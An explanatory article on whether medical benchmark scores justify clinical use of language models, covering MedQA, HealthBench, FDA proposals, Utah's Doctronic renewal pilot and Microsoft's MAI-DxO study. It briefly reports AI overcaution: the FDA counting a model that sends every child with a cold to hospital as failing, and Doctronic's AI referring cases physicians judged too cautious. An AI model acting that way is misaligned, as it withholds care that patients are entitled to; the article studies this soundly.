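# Whether static benchmark pass rates justify deploying language models in clinical settings

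## What medical benchmarks and pass marks are

A medical benchmark is a set of medical tasks with a fixed scoring procedure that researchers and companies use to measure and compare language models. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. They have entered medicine quickly. More than 80% of physicians now use AI tools in their practice, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (Spichak, 2026). Benchmark scores are easy to produce and compare, so they are often the first evidence a hospital or regulator sees about a model, but how much they can justify is disputed.

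A benchmark is static if its questions are the same for every model and do not change in response to a model's answers. A model's pass rate is the share of items it gets right or, where one answer can earn marks on several points, the share of those points it earns. A pass mark is a minimum pass rate set in advance. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) treats such preset thresholds as an ordinary part of study design, and regulators call them acceptance criteria. A pass mark becomes a release criterion when a company, hospital or regulator makes it a condition of clinical use. For example, a score of 90% on a public leaderboard does not bind anyone, but a hospital that requires 90% in its purchasing rules limits which models its doctors can use.

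### An exam question, as in MedQA

MedQA, one of the earliest medical benchmarks for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of doctors' licensing exams. Here is an invented item of the same kind:

> A 61-year-old man has had a dry cough for three weeks. A month ago his doctor prescribed a tablet for high blood pressure. He has no fever, and his chest examination and X-ray are normal. His blood potassium has risen from 4.3 to 5.4 mmol/L since he began the tablet. What is the most likely cause of the cough?
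>
> A. Build-up of bradykinin
> B. Blockade of beta-2 receptors in the airways
> C. Fluid in the air spaces of the lungs
> D. Reactivation of latent tuberculosis

The item takes two steps. The cough and raised potassium point to an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug. These drugs cause a buildup of bradykinin, a substance that irritates the airways, so the answer is A. A program compares the model's letter with the key and awards one point or none, and the pass rate is the number of points divided by the number of questions. Random guessing earns about 25%. The model's reasoning isn't scored, and a model that picks D loses the same point as one that picks B, although D might lead to months of needless tuberculosis drugs in a clinic.

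In *What Disease Does This Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2021) assembled MedQA from real and mock exam questions that were free online: 12,723 in English from the United States, and larger sets in simplified and traditional Chinese. They set aside a tenth for testing (roughly 1,270 of the English questions) and cut each US question to four options by deleting one wrong answer at random. Their best model got 36.7% of the English test questions right. They gave no human score for comparison because examinees vary so much, with the best medical students coming close to full marks and weak ones failing.

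Five years later, the best models have little room left to improve on MedQA. In June 2026 Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in Nature Medicine that compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, GPT 94.2% and the two specialised products around 89%, according to the oncologist Ido Wolf in The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. That means Gemini missed 13 questions and the specialised products missed about 55 each.

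Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, uses the working rule that a benchmark is saturated when the three best models each score at least 85 out of 100. Three of the eight benchmarks it re-ran met that threshold. MedQA was not among the eight, but the scores Wolf gives are well above the threshold. The Nature Medicine study's peer reviewers also raised the possibility of contamination, meaning that the general models may have already seen the published answers in training.

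### A free-text answer, as in HealthBench

Patients and doctors do not usually offer a model four options. To score an answer in free text, clinicians write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain and of errors it should avoid. Suppose a parent writes that their three-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.4 °C and is feeding less than usual, and asks whether to give paracetamol and wait until morning. An invented rubric for the case, with one model's result, might look like this:

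| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to hospital now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean serious infection, even in a baby who looks well | +6 | Yes |
| Lists the signs that call for an ambulance | +4 | No |
| Uses plain words | +3 | Yes |
| Gives a paracetamol dose to use at home before a doctor has seen the baby | −8 | Yes |

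The answer earns 10 + 6 + 3 − 8 = 11 points. The positive criteria add up to 23, so the score is 11/23, or 0.48. Without the dosing advice, the score would have been 19/23, or 0.83.

Two other answers would each earn 13 points, a score of 0.57. The first tells the parent in plain words to go to hospital now, and nothing else. The second explains the danger of infection and lists the signs that call for an ambulance, in equally plain words, but never tells the parent to go to hospital. Only the first gets the baby to a doctor that night. A rubric's average can therefore hide whether an answer met the most important criterion, and a pass mark based on that average has the same weakness.

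OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known benchmark of this type, in 2025. It worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, as TechRound reports. Each criterion carries up to 10 points or a penalty. Another language model, GPT-4.1, grades each answer against the criteria. OpenAI found that these grades agreed with doctors' own about as much as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI also reported at the time that answers from two of its models, GPT-4.1 and o3, had scored higher than answers written by doctors.

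OpenAI now corrects HealthBench scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a 2,000-character answer keeps its score, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then new in ChatGPT, averaged 1,514 characters, so the correction raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. The same model scored 31.4 on HealthBench Hard, a set of challenging conversations, and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which relies on criteria that at least two physicians validated. A hospital that required "90 on HealthBench" would accept or reject this model depending on which of the three it meant. Comparing scores across years is also risky, since a 2025 OpenAI chart put GPT-5 thinking at 67.2 on the main set without mentioning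 a length correction.

A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between models long before any of them nears a perfect score. Nie and colleagues tested eight models, from flagships to small ones, on HealthBench and dropped it from their index because the scores varied too little, with a standard deviation of no more than 4 points.

### HealthBench Professional and the comparison with physicians

OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, tests models on questions from clinicians. OpenAI selected the 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark, reports that the physicians came from 50 countries and 26 specialties. The tasks cover consultation about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more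 physicians wrote and revised each rubric, according to the abstract of OpenAI's paper, as posted on Wizwand. OpenAI deliberately made the set hard. Cases that its recent models had handled poorly are about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool, and in about a third of the tasks physicians were trying to make the model fail.

Physicians answered the same tasks in their own specialties, with web access and unlimited time. The launch scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the later, length-adjusted scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

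| Answers from | Score out of 100 | When published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | Later |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | Later |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (developer version) | 60.5 | Later |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | Launch |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | Later |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | Later |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 | Launch |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | Launch |
| Physicians | 43.7 | Launch |

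The physicians' score of 43.7 is a share of rubric points on unusually hard tasks, so it does not mean that doctors mishandle more than half their cases. A doctor who replies in three correct sentences may miss many of those points. The models outscored the physicians on this test, but OpenAI built the test, selected cases based on where its own models failed, and ran the Claude models itself. Scores also differ between versions of the same model. The August ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0, more than six points below the developer version.

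The overall score also averages across tasks that require very different skills. Nie and colleagues grouped the tasks by the main skill each required, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 on patient communication, 63.6 on clinical decisions and 56.3 on medical calculation. On safety and ethics, the ten leading models ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Some of these groups are small (at most 32 tasks for patient communication), so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but all ten models scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decisions.

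Vishwanath and colleagues first ran 500 HealthBench items alongside MedQA, with three AI models as judges. After the reviewers objected, they added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three physicians from a panel of twelve ranked each set of answers without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt reports in *Medicine* that the general models won all the study's tests, including this one. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and lacked a rigorous reference standard. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, and Oermann replied that the team had disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

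*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), a preprint with a similar design, ranked OpenEvidence first on every measure. Spichak notes that OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. It is therefore still unclear which product gives doctors better answers to real queries, regardless of the gap between them on MedQA.

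### What a score might have to justify

Clinical uses of a model differ mainly in who can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. When a model drafts a discharge summary, the doctor who treated the patient can read it and strike out an allergy the patient never had. Checking is harder when a model informs a clinician, because doctors tend to ask about what they do not know. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. A doctor can easily check the dose against a reference book, but may mistake an error in the second opinion for good reasoning.

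McKinney and colleagues point out that when a model advises a patient directly, often no clinician reviews the advice, and the patient decides what to do. The parent with the feverish baby is in this position.

Other models order tests, change prescriptions or update records. Under supervision, a clinician approves each step before it takes effect. A model acting alone has no such check, so its errors take effect in the patient's care. For this kind of work, it matters a great deal whether a benchmark counts steps or whole tasks. PhysicianBench, another benchmark that Nie and colleagues ran, has 100 tasks in a simulated health record, with 670 checkpoints in all. A task counts as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint in it. Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints and 62% of the tasks. The checkpoint rate might be useful to a supervisor who reviews each step, but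 the task rate is much closer to what matters for a model acting alone.

HealthBench includes patients' questions, HealthBench Professional covers consultation and drafting for clinicians, and PhysicianBench covers actions in a medical record. MedQA does not directly match any of these uses. A high score on one of these benchmarks is at best indirect evidence of performance on the others.

### Three questions about a model

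Arguments about medical benchmarks often run together three questions that need different evidence. Take the baby again.

A fever of 38.4 °C in a three-week-old baby is an emergency. An exam question can test a model's knowledge of this fact fairly directly, although researchers dispute how well exam items measure clinical knowledge (the problem of construct validity).

A model can apply a medical rule correctly on a test and still fail to apply it to a message unlike those in the test. For example, a parent asking about a baby may give the temperature in Fahrenheit, misspell the drug, mention the baby's age only in passing or begin with a question about sleep. To find out whether the model handles such messages well, researchers have to alter the test questions or use real ones.

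Testing whether a model improves care requires comparing people who have it with people who do not, because a parent may ignore correct advice or may have been about to leave for the hospital anyway. For this reason, McKinney and colleagues separate tests of capability from tests of clinical application. They describe a progression of evidence from benchmarks on past cases, to silent use on live cases with the output hidden from staff (also called shadow deployment), to randomised comparison with routine care.

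The evidence is thinnest on the last question. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of the systems in the Nature Medicine study will improve patients' outcomes. Rodman doubts that this kind of proof is the right demand for tools like OpenEvidence, which work as reference material, since nobody expects proof that a reference book saves lives. That defence is much harder to make for a chatbot that tells a parent whether to stay at home than for a tool a doctor uses to look up a dose.

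## How test scores are used to release clinical models

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease or directs treatment can count as a medical device, in which case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell it. On 18 August 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is one of the FDA's most detailed accounts of how test results could count towards releasing devices built on generative AI, which includes language models.

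The FDA's discussion paper has no legal force. The agency says it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes in it, and leaves open whether the law would allow it to adopt the ideas. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and formal rules could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance years after that.

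### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function operates. At the lowest level, it gives information and leaves the decision to the reader, as a heart-risk score does. At higher levels, it recommends a particular step, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts without supervision. The other axis is the harm that would result from relying on a wrong output.

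*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, lists the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash sits low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department sits high, although both only provide information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

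A chatbot that answers the parent of the feverish baby would rank high because it tells the parent what to do and a wrong answer could be fatal. The FDA may rank such tools higher still because patients are less able than clinicians to judge the output, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rank. A chat that starts with a question about sleep can drift into advice to stay at home, so the agency would look at how whole conversations develop.

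Covington points out that the FDA has not yet said how much evidence a company would need for each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to the three existing legal classes of device.

### What the FDA would test

The FDA models its approach on the way doctors train and qualify, and some researchers would extend the analogy to licensing. A company would run benchmarks before release, then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. The agency would judge the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and interface. The law firm WSGR thinks results for the underlying model alone are unlikely to be enough, so a hospital chatbot built on GPT-6 Astra would need its own scores.

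The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarking, in four groups. Each company would test those that fit its product's use and risk.

| Group | Elements | Something a test might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; admitting uncertainty | How soon the model tells a patient to seek care as a conversation grows more worrying |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculation; communication | A correct dose for a patient's weight and kidney function |
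| Generalisability | Robustness; performance across groups of patients | The same advice when the user rewords the question |
| Agentic conduct, for devices that carry out tasks | Planning and acting safely over several steps | A stop for human approval before a step that nobody can undo |

MedQA tests clinical knowledge and, to some extent, analysis and calculation, but it has little to do with the other seven elements. Excess caution also counts as a failure in the FDA's scheme, so a model that sends every child with a cold to hospital would do badly on safety.

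The company would fix its methods and pass marks before running the tests. It would score free text with rubrics that follow clinical guidelines or that experts have validated. Graders, including language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as its grader would seem to fail that condition for any product built on an OpenAI model. The FDA also names contamination and saturation among the weaknesses of public benchmarks and asks whether outside bodies could keep test sets that developers never see.

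It is less clear how a company should choose the pass mark. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, and objects that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. The FDA does suggest comparing the model with an established reference standard, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or a median clinician, meaning one whose performance is in the middle of the range found in practice.

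Whether a model passes can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a panel agrees on the right advice for 100 messages from parents. The median doctor working alone gives that advice for 84 of them, and the model gives it for 88. The model beats the median doctor but would fail if the company required 90% agreement with the panel. WSGR notes that the FDA also raises the options of testing the clinician and the model together, or comparing the model with whatever care patients would get without it, which may be a late appointment or none.

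### Confirming a score, and monitoring after release

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not establish how a product will perform in real clinical use. It describes five forms of clinical confirmation, in order of rising rigour and exposure of patients. For the parents' chatbot they might look like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the chatbot on messages that parents sent last year.
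2. **Shadow deployment.** The chatbot answers live messages, but only the evaluators see its answers.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play worried parents.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge how the chatbot handled real cases, in some designs without knowing which answers came from it.
5. **Prospective study.** The company follows new families from a planned starting point, perhaps assigning them at random to the chatbot or to usual care.

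The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and familiar from other devices, and expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the difficult part. The agency asks for advice on endpoints and sample sizes.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if a company monitors its product more closely afterwards. The company would rerun its benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changed. Independent clinicians would review samples of real conversations, and the company would watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients, data or software change. The product would have to keep meeting its pass mark for as long as it stayed in use. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after release to fill gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been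 reluctant to allow this in practice.

An FDA pilot programme, TEMPO, exempts participating companies from authorisation before release while they collect real-world data, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### UpDoc, a cleared product with a language model inside

Accounts differ on whether the FDA has already cleared a language model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), UpDoc announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. The FDA did clear the product, under number K253281, and Innolitics dates the clearance to 23 December 2025. But the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product never mentions a language model.

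The summary describes an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the insulin plan, the patient reports blood sugar readings by voice or text, and the app replies with instructions under that plan. According to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product as a drug dose calculator. The agency has therefore cleared a product that contains a language model, but has not cleared the model to decide on treatment.

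No benchmark score supported the decision to clear UpDoc's device. The 510(k) summary lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". To get 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. UpDoc also supplied software documentation, with evidence of testing across expected uses, and a usability study with patients and clinicians.

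Under the plan for later updates, which the FDA approved in advance, each update must pass 100% of a set of automated software tests and leave the dosing logic unchanged. A company can require a perfect score on these tests because each has one specified output. A worried patient's question can have many acceptable answers, so setting a pass mark for them requires someone to judge their quality.

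Medical Device Network reports that, according to the FDA, many AI devices on the US market are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks. The agency added that these tests help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

### Utah's pilot with Doctronic

Utah has let the company Doctronic go further than UpDoc. On 6 January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic's AI system would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). A 2024 state law allows temporary waivers of rules for such trials. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

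A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of dispensed drugs, and its AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The AI then recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician.

#### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic's evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 past cases. The company's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reports that the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 496 cases (99.2%) and that the leading diagnosis matched in 405 (81%). So in at least 91 cases, the AI and the clinician disagreed on the leading diagnosis but their plans counted as aligned. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

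All 500 cases were urgent-care telehealth visits, which mostly involve diagnosing a new complaint. Renewing a prescription instead depends on whether a drug still suits someone who may have taken it for years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) later drew a similar distinction, stating that a patient's past records matter most in managing chronic disease, the setting of the pilot.

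In a broader claim, the company told Fortune (2026) that the system matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. The score thus helped justify a trial of prescription renewals, although the study had tested a different task.

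#### Three phases of review

The state relied on physician review as well as that score. A Utah-licensed physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. In the last phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The limit of 250 patients applies to all drugs combined, and the JAMA Health Forum commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same rule. If each patient renewed one drug, there would be an average of 1.3 patients per drug, so the first phase could end with no cases for some drugs on the list.

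Doctronic must report several measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how many renewals reach the pharmacy. The agreement's list of these measures does not include passing levels. State officials have said only that the first phase must show consistent safety before the second begins, so the decision to advance seems to depend largely on their judgement.

#### Results of the first five months

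Utah published the first results of its AI prescribing pilot in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with the recommended renewals 91% of the time, but Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

Both are correct, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* makes clear. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, in the rest. A second physician then looked at those remaining cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate on the information that the AI had gathered. At these rates, 1,000 requests would divide as follows:

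| AI's recommendation | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First wants more information, second would renew | 43 |
| Renew | Neither would renew without more information | 22 |
| Send to a physician | Physician agrees | 193 |
| Send to a physician | Physician finds this too cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure better indicates how often a doctor would sign what the AI proposes. A second opinion could only raise the rate, because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved. Another doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review.

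A request for more information does not mean the renewal would have harmed the patient. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

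#### The licensing board's objection

Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who refill without one may spend years on outdated treatment.

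The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician still approved every renewal. That defence applies only to the first phase. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also raised concerns about the pilot in a letter to the board and urged it to press for strong safeguards.

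The state proposed changes in its memorandum of 6 May, after members of the pharmacy and medical boards had criticised particular drugs on the list. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and requiring patients on blood thinners such as apixaban to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal. The office had cited the exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as a safeguard, yet it proposed a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. An agreement rate averaged over about 190 drugs could not have shown which of them needed such rules.

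In August the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state and the board had set up a joint working group.

### Scores at product launches, and rules in Europe

Some health features reach users without any such review. MedTech Dive reports that in 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness advice. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices.

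Where no regulator sets a condition for release, the developer decides which scores to publish and what they justify. OpenAI published a HealthBench Professional comparison with physicians when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, and it has published HealthBench results for later models. A hospital can use these comparisons to choose between products, but it cannot learn from them how low a score would have led OpenAI to hold a model back.

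European law does not prescribe a benchmark score for language models either. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to assess and document clinical data on a device's safety and performance, and to update this clinical evaluation after release. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, much as the FDA suggests defining acceptance criteria in advance. Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also call for clinical evaluation, and since June 2025 they have included stricter duties to monitor devices in use.

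## The case for release on a passed test followed by monitoring

Several physicians and policy researchers want to admit language models to clinical work in much the same way as doctors. In the United States, a medical graduate passes the three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), treats patients under supervision as a resident, and then practises under a licence that must be renewed. The examination covers a small part of what the doctor will see, and supervision and later checks make up for some of what it leaves out.

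### Licensing a model like a doctor

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), an article in JAMA Internal Medicine, Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed that a new federal board license clinical language models. They note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, while a language model can work across many areas of medicine. Responsibility is also harder to trace, because one company may build the model, another fine-tune it and a third add plug-ins, according to Penn LDI, the university's institute of health economics. Under the proposal, a model would take an equivalent of the national board examinations and then serve a "residency". Supervision would continue after that, and liability would rise with the model's autonomy, according to Dattani's *From Software to Practitioner*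 (2025).

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel applied the idea of testing before release and monitoring afterwards to models that decide on care without a clinician checking each case. They argue in JAMA that existing rules are poorly suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems and that licensing based on continuing clinical evaluation would be safer. Hodges (2026) reproduces the opening of their paper in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*.

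Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three USMLE steps and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work at the centre under supervision, with clinicians reviewing the cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. It would receive a licence only after that, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone. The licence would cover that setting, last a year or two and depend on continued monitoring.

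A pass mark set at the human median would probably screen out few leading models, since they already score near the ceiling on MedQA's licensing-style questions. Screening would therefore depend mostly on the supervised period, including how many patients it covers and how closely clinicians monitor the model.

Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, put even less weight on a test before release. Oscar Freyer says that rules "must evolve beyond static paradigms" (TU Dresden, 2025). In the short term, the group suggests, regulators could accept that a product is a medical device but not enforce some requirements, or could stop classifying certain systems as devices, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden centre where Freyer works. Later, developers could choose alternative pathways to approval,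 and regulators would rely more on how a product performs in use. This goes well beyond what Bergman describes, because a regulator could allow a product into use before anyone had supervised it on real patients.

Rittenberg (2025), in an editorial sympathetic to Bressman's proposal, sees gaps in the analogy and argues that a central body would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before release. Medical boards know how to license people, but it is unclear whether anyone could assemble the same expertise for AI. The editorial also leaves open who would be liable for a licensed model's mistakes.

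### The cost of waiting

A regulator that delays models to protect patients from bad ones also harms patients who would have benefited from good ones, although nobody can identify them. Bergman's case for licensing starts with these patients. Bergman thinks AI that only helps existing clinicians work faster cannot make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. AI that handles some care with little or no supervision would add capacity. For a patient who now waits weeks for an appointment or drives hours to reach one, the alternative to an imperfect model is often no care that day. Axios quotes advocates who see the greatest risk in continuing to rely on "a system that cannot meet current or future demand".

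Trials are also slow compared with AI development. In 2025, Microsoft reported its main results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system described below, using OpenAI's o3 model. By the time a journal published the study in October 2026, the best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had already released newer models. If a hospital had started a two-year trial of the o3 version in 2025, it would still have been enrolling patients after Microsoft had switched to newer models.

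Supporters add that clinicians make mistakes too, so a model should have to beat the care patients actually get. An OpenAI model given emergency patients' details and histories made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

Emanuel has since taken the argument further in an August 2026 JAMA essay, written with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. According to Medical Economics, a clinician who corrects the AI would then be likely to make care worse, presumably by overruling some right answers. The essay projects that AI will be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

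This is in tension with the licensing proposal that Emanuel co-wrote, in which clinicians review a model's cases before it works alone. The two can be reconciled if the reviewers measure the model's decisions without changing them. But a reviewer who spotted a dangerous decision during the trial period would then have to let it stand or spoil the measurement, and no hospital could ask its doctors to make that choice. The essay's premise also needs evidence for each task, since a model that is better on average may still be worse at recognising, say, a sick newborn.

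### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

The largest gap between models and doctors in this debate comes from MAI-DxO, which Microsoft tested on simulated patients. In the original design, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025 into exercises that unfold step by step.

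A doctor or model reads two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the case, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the correct diagnosis. The researchers also add up the price of the visits and tests.

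MAI-DxO is a layer of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one vetoes expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others' work. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases to guard against memorised answers, since many of these appeared after the models' training ended.

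The 2026 study in Science added a set of more typical emergency cases. The scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) and Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), a Ukrainian report that gives results for the underlying models.

| Who made the diagnosis | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
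|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 36% with references, 22% without | 47% |
| MAI-DxO, main result | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | Little different from GPT-5 with MAI-DxO |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | About 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with MAI-DxO | Almost 87% | About 85% |

The physicians were generalists working alone on cases that specialists or teams would normally handle. Using textbooks and the internet raised their score on the hard cases by 14 points, more than the panel of simulated doctors added to GPT-5's score. The 2025 preprint reported that physicians scored 20% and that the system was four times as accurate. In the 2026 results, the system was about 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with references.

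The emergency cases matter more for the human-baseline argument because they are closer to ordinary work, and the models' lead there is still large. However, a simulation removes much of what a doctor relies on, such as seeing the patient or talking to a colleague. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, on multiple-choice tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". His criticism partly applies to Microsoft's own hard cases, because each starts with a short summary, and in the 2025 design the Gatekeeper answered questions about the patient's history in clinical language.

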